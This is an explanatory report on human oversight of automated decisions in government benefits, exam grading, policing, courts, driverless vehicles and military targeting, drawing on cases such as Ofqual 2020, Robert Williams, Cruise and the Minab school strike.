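| II | Software may decide alone | Notice beforehand, and reasons with any refusal | One expert | None |
| III | A person makes the final decision | As for Level II, plus published documentation of the system | One expert | The department's top official |
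| IV | A person makes the final decision | As for Level III | Two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a Government of Canada consultation draft, proposed extending the requirements for notice and senior approval to Level I. It also proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to increase transparency and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to The Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

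Small changes in the score matter most near the border between Levels II and III, because a person must make the final decision from Level III up. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the system's score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the software is allowed to decide alone. This may be reasonable, since a good audit trail can protect people better than a clerk who signs everything. But the department awards itself the points for precautions. The instructions also tell it to choose the lowest-scoring answer when it does not know the right one, so on the risk questions, a department that knows less about its system can end up with fewer safeguards.

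### One benefit, step by step

Employment Insurance pays Canadians who lose their jobs, usually 55% of their insured earnings up to a limit. When new information arrives, such as a corrected pay record from an employer, officers may have to recalculate a claim. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports about 300,000 recalculations a year, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an ended or dormant claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme would close the cases with no predicted change, and officers would concentrate on the others.

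The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, in which the model scored 30 points and was rated Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, because the model uses personal information from several sources and connects to other systems. Seven came from questions about the model's effects. The department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point. The effect on the environment also added one point. The department answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high.

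At Level I, the department did not have to notify claimants, consult an outside expert or involve a person in each decision. It promised random manual checks of claims with no predicted change, and an officer would recalculate any claim if the claimant inquired.

Suppose an employer corrects a claimant's record after her claim has ended, showing that her weekly pay was C$40 higher. The programme owes her another C$22 a week, or C$660 over 30 weeks. If the model predicts no change, the programme closes the case and she loses the money. She has the right to ask about it, but nobody has told her that she might be owed more.

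The department recognises this as the worst case. It reports that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%", which could mean two things. If 90% of the cases the model closes involve no change, closing 100,000 cases leaves 10,000 claims paid at the wrong amount, some too low and some too high. If the model instead identifies 90% of the cases that involve no change, the figure does not show how many underpaid claimants it misses.

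Some of the department's answers are also hard to reconcile. It said that the model would not be difficult to explain but could not give reasons for its decisions. It classified the model as partial automation that supports an officer, although the model was meant to close cases without an officer recalculating them.

The model may still help claimants overall. Officers who spend less time on files that lead to no change can reach other underpaid people sooner, and a case at the bottom of a backlog of over a million might otherwise wait for years. The weak point is that claimants get no notice. A one-line letter saying that new information had arrived and the department had not recalculated the claim would cost far less than a human review.

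Another assessment for the same programme, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, has a Level II rating, which brings heavier duties, including notice and reasons with any refusal, but still allows software to decide alone. Even these duties might not have applied to the woman owed C$660, because a department could argue that it had not refused her anything.

### Whether departments follow the procedure

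In November 2025 Canada published a register of its federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They found few signs of completed impact assessments, and cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public one. The other 96% did not necessarily break the rules. About 86% of the registered systems are for government staff, and many of them translate or search documents without making decisions about people. But the border agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers draws on 28 banks of personal data, and the register has almost no information about how officers review its flags. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, is not listed under that name.

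On paper, the directive would have caught Robodebt, since it covers simple rules as well as AI, requires legal advice at the concept stage and makes departments publish how a system processes data. But like Green's institutional oversight, it relies on officials to give an honest description of a system they want.

### German and French limits on full automation

German law restricts full automation by type of decision rather than by risk score. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An official has discretion if she may choose between outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. She has a margin of judgement if she applies a standard that courts check only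 in part, as when marking an exam. Registering a car involves neither, and German traffic law lets authorities automate it fully.

Tax and social benefits have their own statutes. The Social Code allows full automation of a benefit decision if nothing in the case calls for an official. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the software would otherwise miss, such as an explanation on a form that an employer's record is wrong.

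A rule like section 35a would have forced Robodebt's designers to obtain legislation before removing officials from the process, and a parliament might have asked how the software calculated the debts. The rule would not have stopped the division itself, because arithmetic involves no discretion. It also would not have applied to the Dutch childcare scandal, where officials made the decisions.

France allows public authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, but the Constitutional Council attached conditions in June 2018. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm. If the person appeals to the authority, it may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The authority must also have enough control over the system to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the case. The Council concluded that authorities may not base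 a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

This rules out a system that changes between claimants in ways nobody has checked. An authority can still train a model on past cases, freeze it, test it and approve each new version. The rule guards against changes officials do not know about, but a frozen model can be wrong from its first day. The rule would probably not have covered the Dutch model, which Amnesty International described as self-learning, for the same reason that section 35a would not.

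### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Ofqual expected the estimates to be generous, so it largely replaced them with grades from a model. For each school and subject, the model took the grades of recent years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank.

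Suppose 20 students at a school take chemistry. In recent years one student in ten there got an A and nobody got the top grade, A*. If this year's group has similar earlier results, the model awards about two As. The student ranked third gets a B, even if she would have earned an A* in the exam.

The model could not produce reliable grades from very small classes, so teachers' estimates were used in full where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, and in part where it had up to 15. Private schools tend to have small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. The rule therefore favoured students at private schools, even though it did not mention wealth.

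The results came out on 13 August. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, as the EDPS notes, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Individual appeals offered little help. There were no exam papers to re-mark, and students could not appeal for themselves. Their schools could appeal if someone had used the wrong data, or if they could show that past results were a poor guide to that year's students.

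There were also far too many grades to review. The model had lowered roughly 280,000 A-level grades, which decide university places. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken 140,000 hours, or 1,750 people working full time for ten days, and universities needed the outcomes within weeks. The model was also meant to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, so many successful appeals would have defeated its purpose. The government gave up after four days and let students keep their teacher's estimate if it was higher. The share of A and A* grades then rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two fifths, which put students from other years at a disadvantage when they competed for the same places.

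Article 22 of the GDPR applied in Britain at the time, but Ofqual maintained that it was not making automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Germany's restriction on automating decisions that involve a margin of judgement would have been a clearer obstacle, at least if a court had treated the teachers' rankings as mere input.

A better test before launch could have revealed the problem. Ofqual tested the model on 2019, when the real grades were known, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. The test therefore could not show how much damage a wrong ranking would do. Ofqual published the technical details on results day, too late for outside statisticians to point out this flaw before launch. Canada's requirement to publish an expert review before launch is aimed at this kind of failure, and such a review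 would have taken Ofqual a few weeks at most.

### Predicting who will offend

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits, such as nationality, place of residence or level of debt, to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it.

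From 2017, Durham's police force used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a well-known British example of crime prediction, to sort people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The model used 34 pieces of data, mostly about past offences but also age, sex and postcode. An officer decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme, and the score influenced that choice. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the recommendation, though that alone does not prove that they deferred to it.

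The EU ban would probably not have stopped HART, even if it had applied in Britain. The officer had the arrest file as well as the score, so a police force could argue that the assessment did not rest solely on profiling. The AI Act treats such tools as high-risk, so a force may use them under human oversight. The officer's role would therefore have made the tool legal, even though she may have deferred to the score.

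New British rules on automated police decisions, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, came into force on 5 February 2026. Police could previously make a significant decision by software alone only if a law required or authorised it. They now generally need only provide the same safeguards as companies, including notice and a chance to contest the decision. The stricter condition remains for sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies someone, unless the person explicitly consents. Benefits offices and schools follow parallel provisions in the UK GDPR, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*.

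The safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the British public sector by the London innovation office LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that a token review does not count as meaningful involvement. Under the police rules, anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, so a suspect scored by HART could argue that the officer only confirmed a profile.

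Police may omit the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid harming an investigation or to protect public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption makes sense because police cannot always tell someone under investigation in advance. But she may not learn of the decision until after they have reconsidered it, with no chance to correct the facts they used. The rules would have given people scored by HART an argument to make, but would not have required Durham to check whether the scores were right.

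### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

The EU AI Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need national legislation and prior approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can ask for approval up to 24 hours after they start. None of the exceptions would have covered Nikolay Glukhin's solo demonstration on the Moscow metro. But the ban covers only live identification, and police can also identify a protester later from pictures on social media.

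Most known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition have followed searches of recorded images, in which software compares a picture of the culprit with a database and returns the closest matches. If the database holds 10 million photos and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search will return about ten strangers, whether or not it also finds the culprit. Even if the culprit is on the list, a person picked from it at random would be innocent about ten times out of eleven.

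In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours for a theft he did not commit. Someone had stolen watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018. The state police ran a blurry still from the security video through face recognition software, and an examiner passed on Williams's old driving licence photo as a lead. A detective then put the photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft itself, picked it out.

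For systems that identify people at a distance, the AI Act will require at least two trained people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule now takes effect in December 2027 with the Act's other high-risk duties, and a country may exempt its police if it considers the check disproportionate. If each checker wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. But the software picks people who look like the culprit, so both checkers see the same misleading resemblance and will often make the same mistake. In Williams's case, the examiner and the contractor both accepted the match.

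Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit deals with this better. The city paid him $300,000, and its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a lineup that directly follows one. Before they put someone it matched in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

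These terms would have stopped Williams's arrest, because the detective had no evidence apart from the match and the lineup. They would also have stopped the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police detained in February 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. In her case, the carjacking victim picked her photo. Even a real witness can choose the wrong person if the software has already found someone who looks like the culprit. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint is better evidence because it does not depend on resemblance.

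The settlement binds only Detroit. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. The EU's two-person check would apply across the EU, but it is weaker than the settlement because it requires only a second look at the match and no other evidence. A separate provision of the AI Act forbids police to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of such a search. A police force could claim that a lineup was additional evidence, so Detroit's explicit rule on lineups matters.

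### Risk scores in court

American courts have used risk scores for decades, mostly to decide on bail, parole and supervision. But *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, concerned a prison sentence. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

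Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation the company kept as a trade secret. He also objected that the program based his score on what groups of other people had done and took account of his sex. The court rejected the appeal, reasoning that Loomis could see the score and check the answers and public records used to produce it. Under the ruling, judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about unequal results for minorities.

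These conditions are weak protection against an inaccurate score. The judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without the score, which any judge can say. The required warnings may also do little, judging by the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment and the parole study.

Seeing the inputs is also less useful than the Wisconsin court assumed. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a good record, found a wrong answer about his behaviour in his COMPAS assessment after a parole board turned him down in 2016. He could show that the answer was wrong but not how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. The company could have shown the effect without publishing its formula, by changing that answer and reporting the new score. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a similar kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

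## Driverless vehicles

Courts and police forces usually have a person review the software's output before a decision, even if that person sometimes only confirms a score. Nobody approves a driverless taxi's turns or braking. Governments that allow such cars rely instead on approval before use, operating limits and a company that is responsible for the driving. Developers first paid operators to sit behind the wheel and watch the software, but a death in Arizona showed the weakness of that arrangement.

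### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, KQED reported. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software could not predict her path. It classified her as a bicycle moving in front of the car only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 43 mph a car covers about 19 metres a second, so the car was about 115 metres away when it first detected her and 23 metres away when it classified her as a bicycle.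 A car braking hard from that speed needs about 26 metres to stop.

Uber kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off while Uber's software was driving. The system was also not designed to alert the operator, according to the preliminary findings that Connecticut Public (2018) quotes. So Vasquez had to notice the danger herself. She told investigators she had been watching the system's display, but the police concluded that she had been watching a television programme.

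The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (November 2019). It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that rarely needs help. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

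Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so the company's responsibility never went to trial, and Vasquez, the operator, served as the moral crumple zone. Better supervision might have kept her eyes on the road, but she would still have had to watch for hours in case she needed to intervene within a few seconds.

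### Who answers under the British Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* stops treating the person in the car as the supervisor. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the Act's safety principles, under which authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make the roads safer overall. Each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, how a person switches the feature on and off, and whether somebody must be in the car and able to take control.

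If somebody must be in the vehicle, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge. Suppose a commuter switches on an authorised feature on a motorway and the car drives too close to the vehicle in front. She commits no offence, because a user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes liable again as an ordinary driver once the time allowed has passed. She may therefore stop watching the road, but she must stay awake so that she can respond to the signal.

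A robotaxi has nobody on board to take over the driving, so the UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the journey, for instance by dealing with a breakdown. Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how it drives. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains that the government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer meets the safety test. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or provide false safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

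If a self-driving car injures a cyclist, she can claim from its insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but she doesn't have to show which part of the software failed. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can also order a company that breaks its regulatory duties to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

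Much of this is still a plan. The government needs secondary legislation to bring the full system into operation and is aiming for 2027, according to a September 2026 article by Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare. In 2025 ministers announced that companies could run small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

### The evidence a company needs before approval

California already has driverless taxis and approves them in stages. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to carry the public. At each stage it must cover 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by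 evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe.

The mileage alone proves very little. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A system that crashed three times as often would still be more likely than not to cover 50,000 miles without a crash. By the rule of three, a company would need about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that its cars probably crash less often than people, and about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show the same for deaths. No company could drive that far before its first approval, so the approval has to rest mainly on the safety case.

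The United Nations has taken the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a forum of its Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. Countries that use the approval text have six months to object, so it could not take effect before the end of December.

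The text for countries such as the United States requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor and report on its vehicles after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, notes that the text does not set one performance figure that every vehicle must reach. A single figure would be easier to check, but no new company could drive enough miles to prove it had met one for serious crashes. An official must instead judge an argument that the manufacturer wrote about the hazards it thought of. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

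### Tickets without a driver

Police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not issue a ticket, because state law required the recipient to be a licensed human driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which can correct the car's behaviour (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026).

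Under the DMV's memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to the company's representative. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. A DMV review can lead to a correction in every car, whereas a fine would matter little to a company of Waymo's size.

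The procedure relies on the company to report unfavorable information about itself. A California company has already left the worst part out of a crash report, so having the police send a copy directly to the DMV would be an easy precaution.

### Cruise and the duty to report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about six metres underneath it.

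Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. Outside lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff knew about the dragging before the meeting but let the video "speak for itself", although a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback. The lawyers found bad judgement and hostility to regulators but no plan to deceive them.

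Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also omitted the dragging. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automation was active within 30 seconds of the impact. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

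Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The suspension was a far heavier penalty than the fines, and it gives other companies a strong reason to report fully, but also a strong reason to hide a bad crash if they expect to succeed. Cruise failed to hide the details of its crash because another agency had seen the full recording. A rule requiring companies to hand over the car's complete recording of every serious crash would leave less room for a selective account.

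### Keeping Waymo off the freeways

The April rules let the DMV restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive without suspending its whole permit. It imposed such a limit in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's cars still drive on ordinary streets. The company also suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

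Waymo says it checks every new version of its software against its safety framework before release. Yet its cars entered a construction zone again after it had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and made changes. The case supports monitoring after launch, because the later incidents revealed that the correction was inadequate when the company's own trials had not. As in Robodebt, one fault can affect every case, here every car that reaches the closure.

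### Driverless and human crash rates

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Companies must report to NHTSA even minor crashes that few drivers would report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's own published comparison covers more miles and concentrates on injuries.

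| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to 2024 | Serious enough to report | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to 2024 | Reportable, with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

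The first row shows a reduction of 68%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, would be 47% below even the lower benchmark.

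Some of the gap in injuries would exist even without better driving, because about half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Too few cyclists were hit to support a conclusion either way. Neither comparison covers freeways, so they can't resolve the DMV's concern. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the human rate in the institute's data, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, and a fleet no safer than people would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

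Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since the average includes distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo responds with a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. That comparison accounts for old cars but not for distracted drivers. The British standard of a careful and competent driver excludes drunk and distracted driving, so a company could beat the American averages and still fail the British test.

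A crash rate also omits dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. The Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that overall safety figures can work as publicity that plays down such cases. Waymo's figures are still good evidence that its cars are safer than typical drivers on city streets, but they don't cover other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to publish them.

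### What remote staff do

Companies that run driverless cars still employ people to help the cars remotely. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a data link. A remote assistant only answers the car's questions, and the car keeps driving itself. Waymo says its cars contact an assistant in difficult or unusual situations, such as when a car can't tell whether a lane is closed. California's new rules set licensing and training requirements for both kinds of staff, but NHTSA's crash data do not distinguish between them.

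Remote assistants cannot prevent most crashes. A car at 30 mph travels about 130 metres in ten seconds, which is little time for someone to open a video feed and understand the scene. Remote assistance also has the usual weakness of escalation, because it depends on the car's software to detect when it needs help. If the software treats a closed lane as open, that mistake will not trigger a request for help.

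Remote staff can also run out of capacity when many cars need them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions where the traffic lights had failed, and the company said a surge of requests for confirmation had delayed its replies. For example, if 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every 100 minutes, an average of ten staff are busy at any time. If each car needs that help every five minutes during a power cut, the average rises to 200.

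CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that state senator Dave Cortese has proposed a limit on how many cars one remote operator may monitor. A limit of 50 would guarantee 20 operators for those 1,000 cars, but an ordinary day requires 10 and the power cut would require 200. California already makes companies answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. A similar deadline for answering requests from the cars would force a company either to have enough staff for a bad day or to take cars off the road when it does not.

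## Weapons

A missile in flight cannot stop and wait for help, as a driverless taxi can when it cannot interpret a road. Nobody can appeal against a strike or reverse it. Checking a random sample of past strikes may prevent later mistakes, but it cannot help people already killed. Control over weapons therefore depends mostly on what people decide before launch and whether they can still intervene before impact.

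### What control can mean

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. This widely used definition appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Such a weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type of warship. It need not use AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons. A drone that steers itself but leaves the choice of target to an operator does not qualify.

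An army can keep a person in the loop by requiring someone to approve each strike. This is too slow for some defensive weapons. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so a ship's guns fire automatically while a sailor watches and can stop them. If a weapon is far away and the enemy jams the radio link, its operator can no longer stop it, which is one reason to build weapons that disable themselves when they lose contact.

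Commanders can also set limits before launch. Suppose a drone searches for military trucks and carries enough warheads to hit everything it selects. The number of civilian trucks it would wrongly select is roughly

civilian trucks per hour in each square kilometre × area × hours × false match rate.

With four civilian trucks an hour in each square kilometre and a false match rate of one in 1,000, a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour has about a 4% chance of a wrong strike. Searching 100 square kilometres for 24 hours would lead to almost ten wrong strikes on average. Limits on area and duration reduce that number, and using the weapon only where there are no civilians brings it close to zero. Restricting it to warships or radars also helps, because few civilian objects resemble them. The weak point in this estimate is the false match rate, which a commander may not know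 in battle and which an enemy can raise with decoys.

Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013. No treaty defines the phrase, but it usually means that the person ordering an attack understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge that attack, and can stop it if circumstances change. On this reading, approving each strike with a click may not be enough.

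### Systems that recommend targets

A target recommendation system analyses intelligence and proposes whom or what to strike. A person then approves the target, and a separate weapon hits it. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such tools, but the results can be nearly the same if the approval takes only seconds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. An autonomous weapon with the same error rate would strike all 50. An officer who glances at each file and catches 10% of the errors would still approve 45, while one who has time to investigate and catches 60% would approve 20.

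In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described approvals of this kind in Gaza. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom software called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, and the check would miss almost every civilian man on the list.

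Trained soldiers can defer to a machine too, as the West Point cadets sometimes did. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg the strike killed about 120 children, while a UN-backed mission counted 157 dead. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Most public information about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials, so it may be incomplete or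 favour those who talked.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. Satellite images later showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as military.

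American planners were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps propose and rank targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, officials said some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

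American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending an extra hour on each would have taken 84 analysts one 12-hour day. The Pentagon may not have had that many people with the right training, but the number of targets alone does not explain why nobody noticed a school that operated openly.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as its maker intended and still pass on a wrong record. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

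Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon because it insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

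Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans make the final decisions on what to attack and when. No published report shows that AI chose the school by itself, or how long anyone spent approving the strike. If Cooper is right, the strike involved no autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, and a ban on such weapons would not have prevented it.

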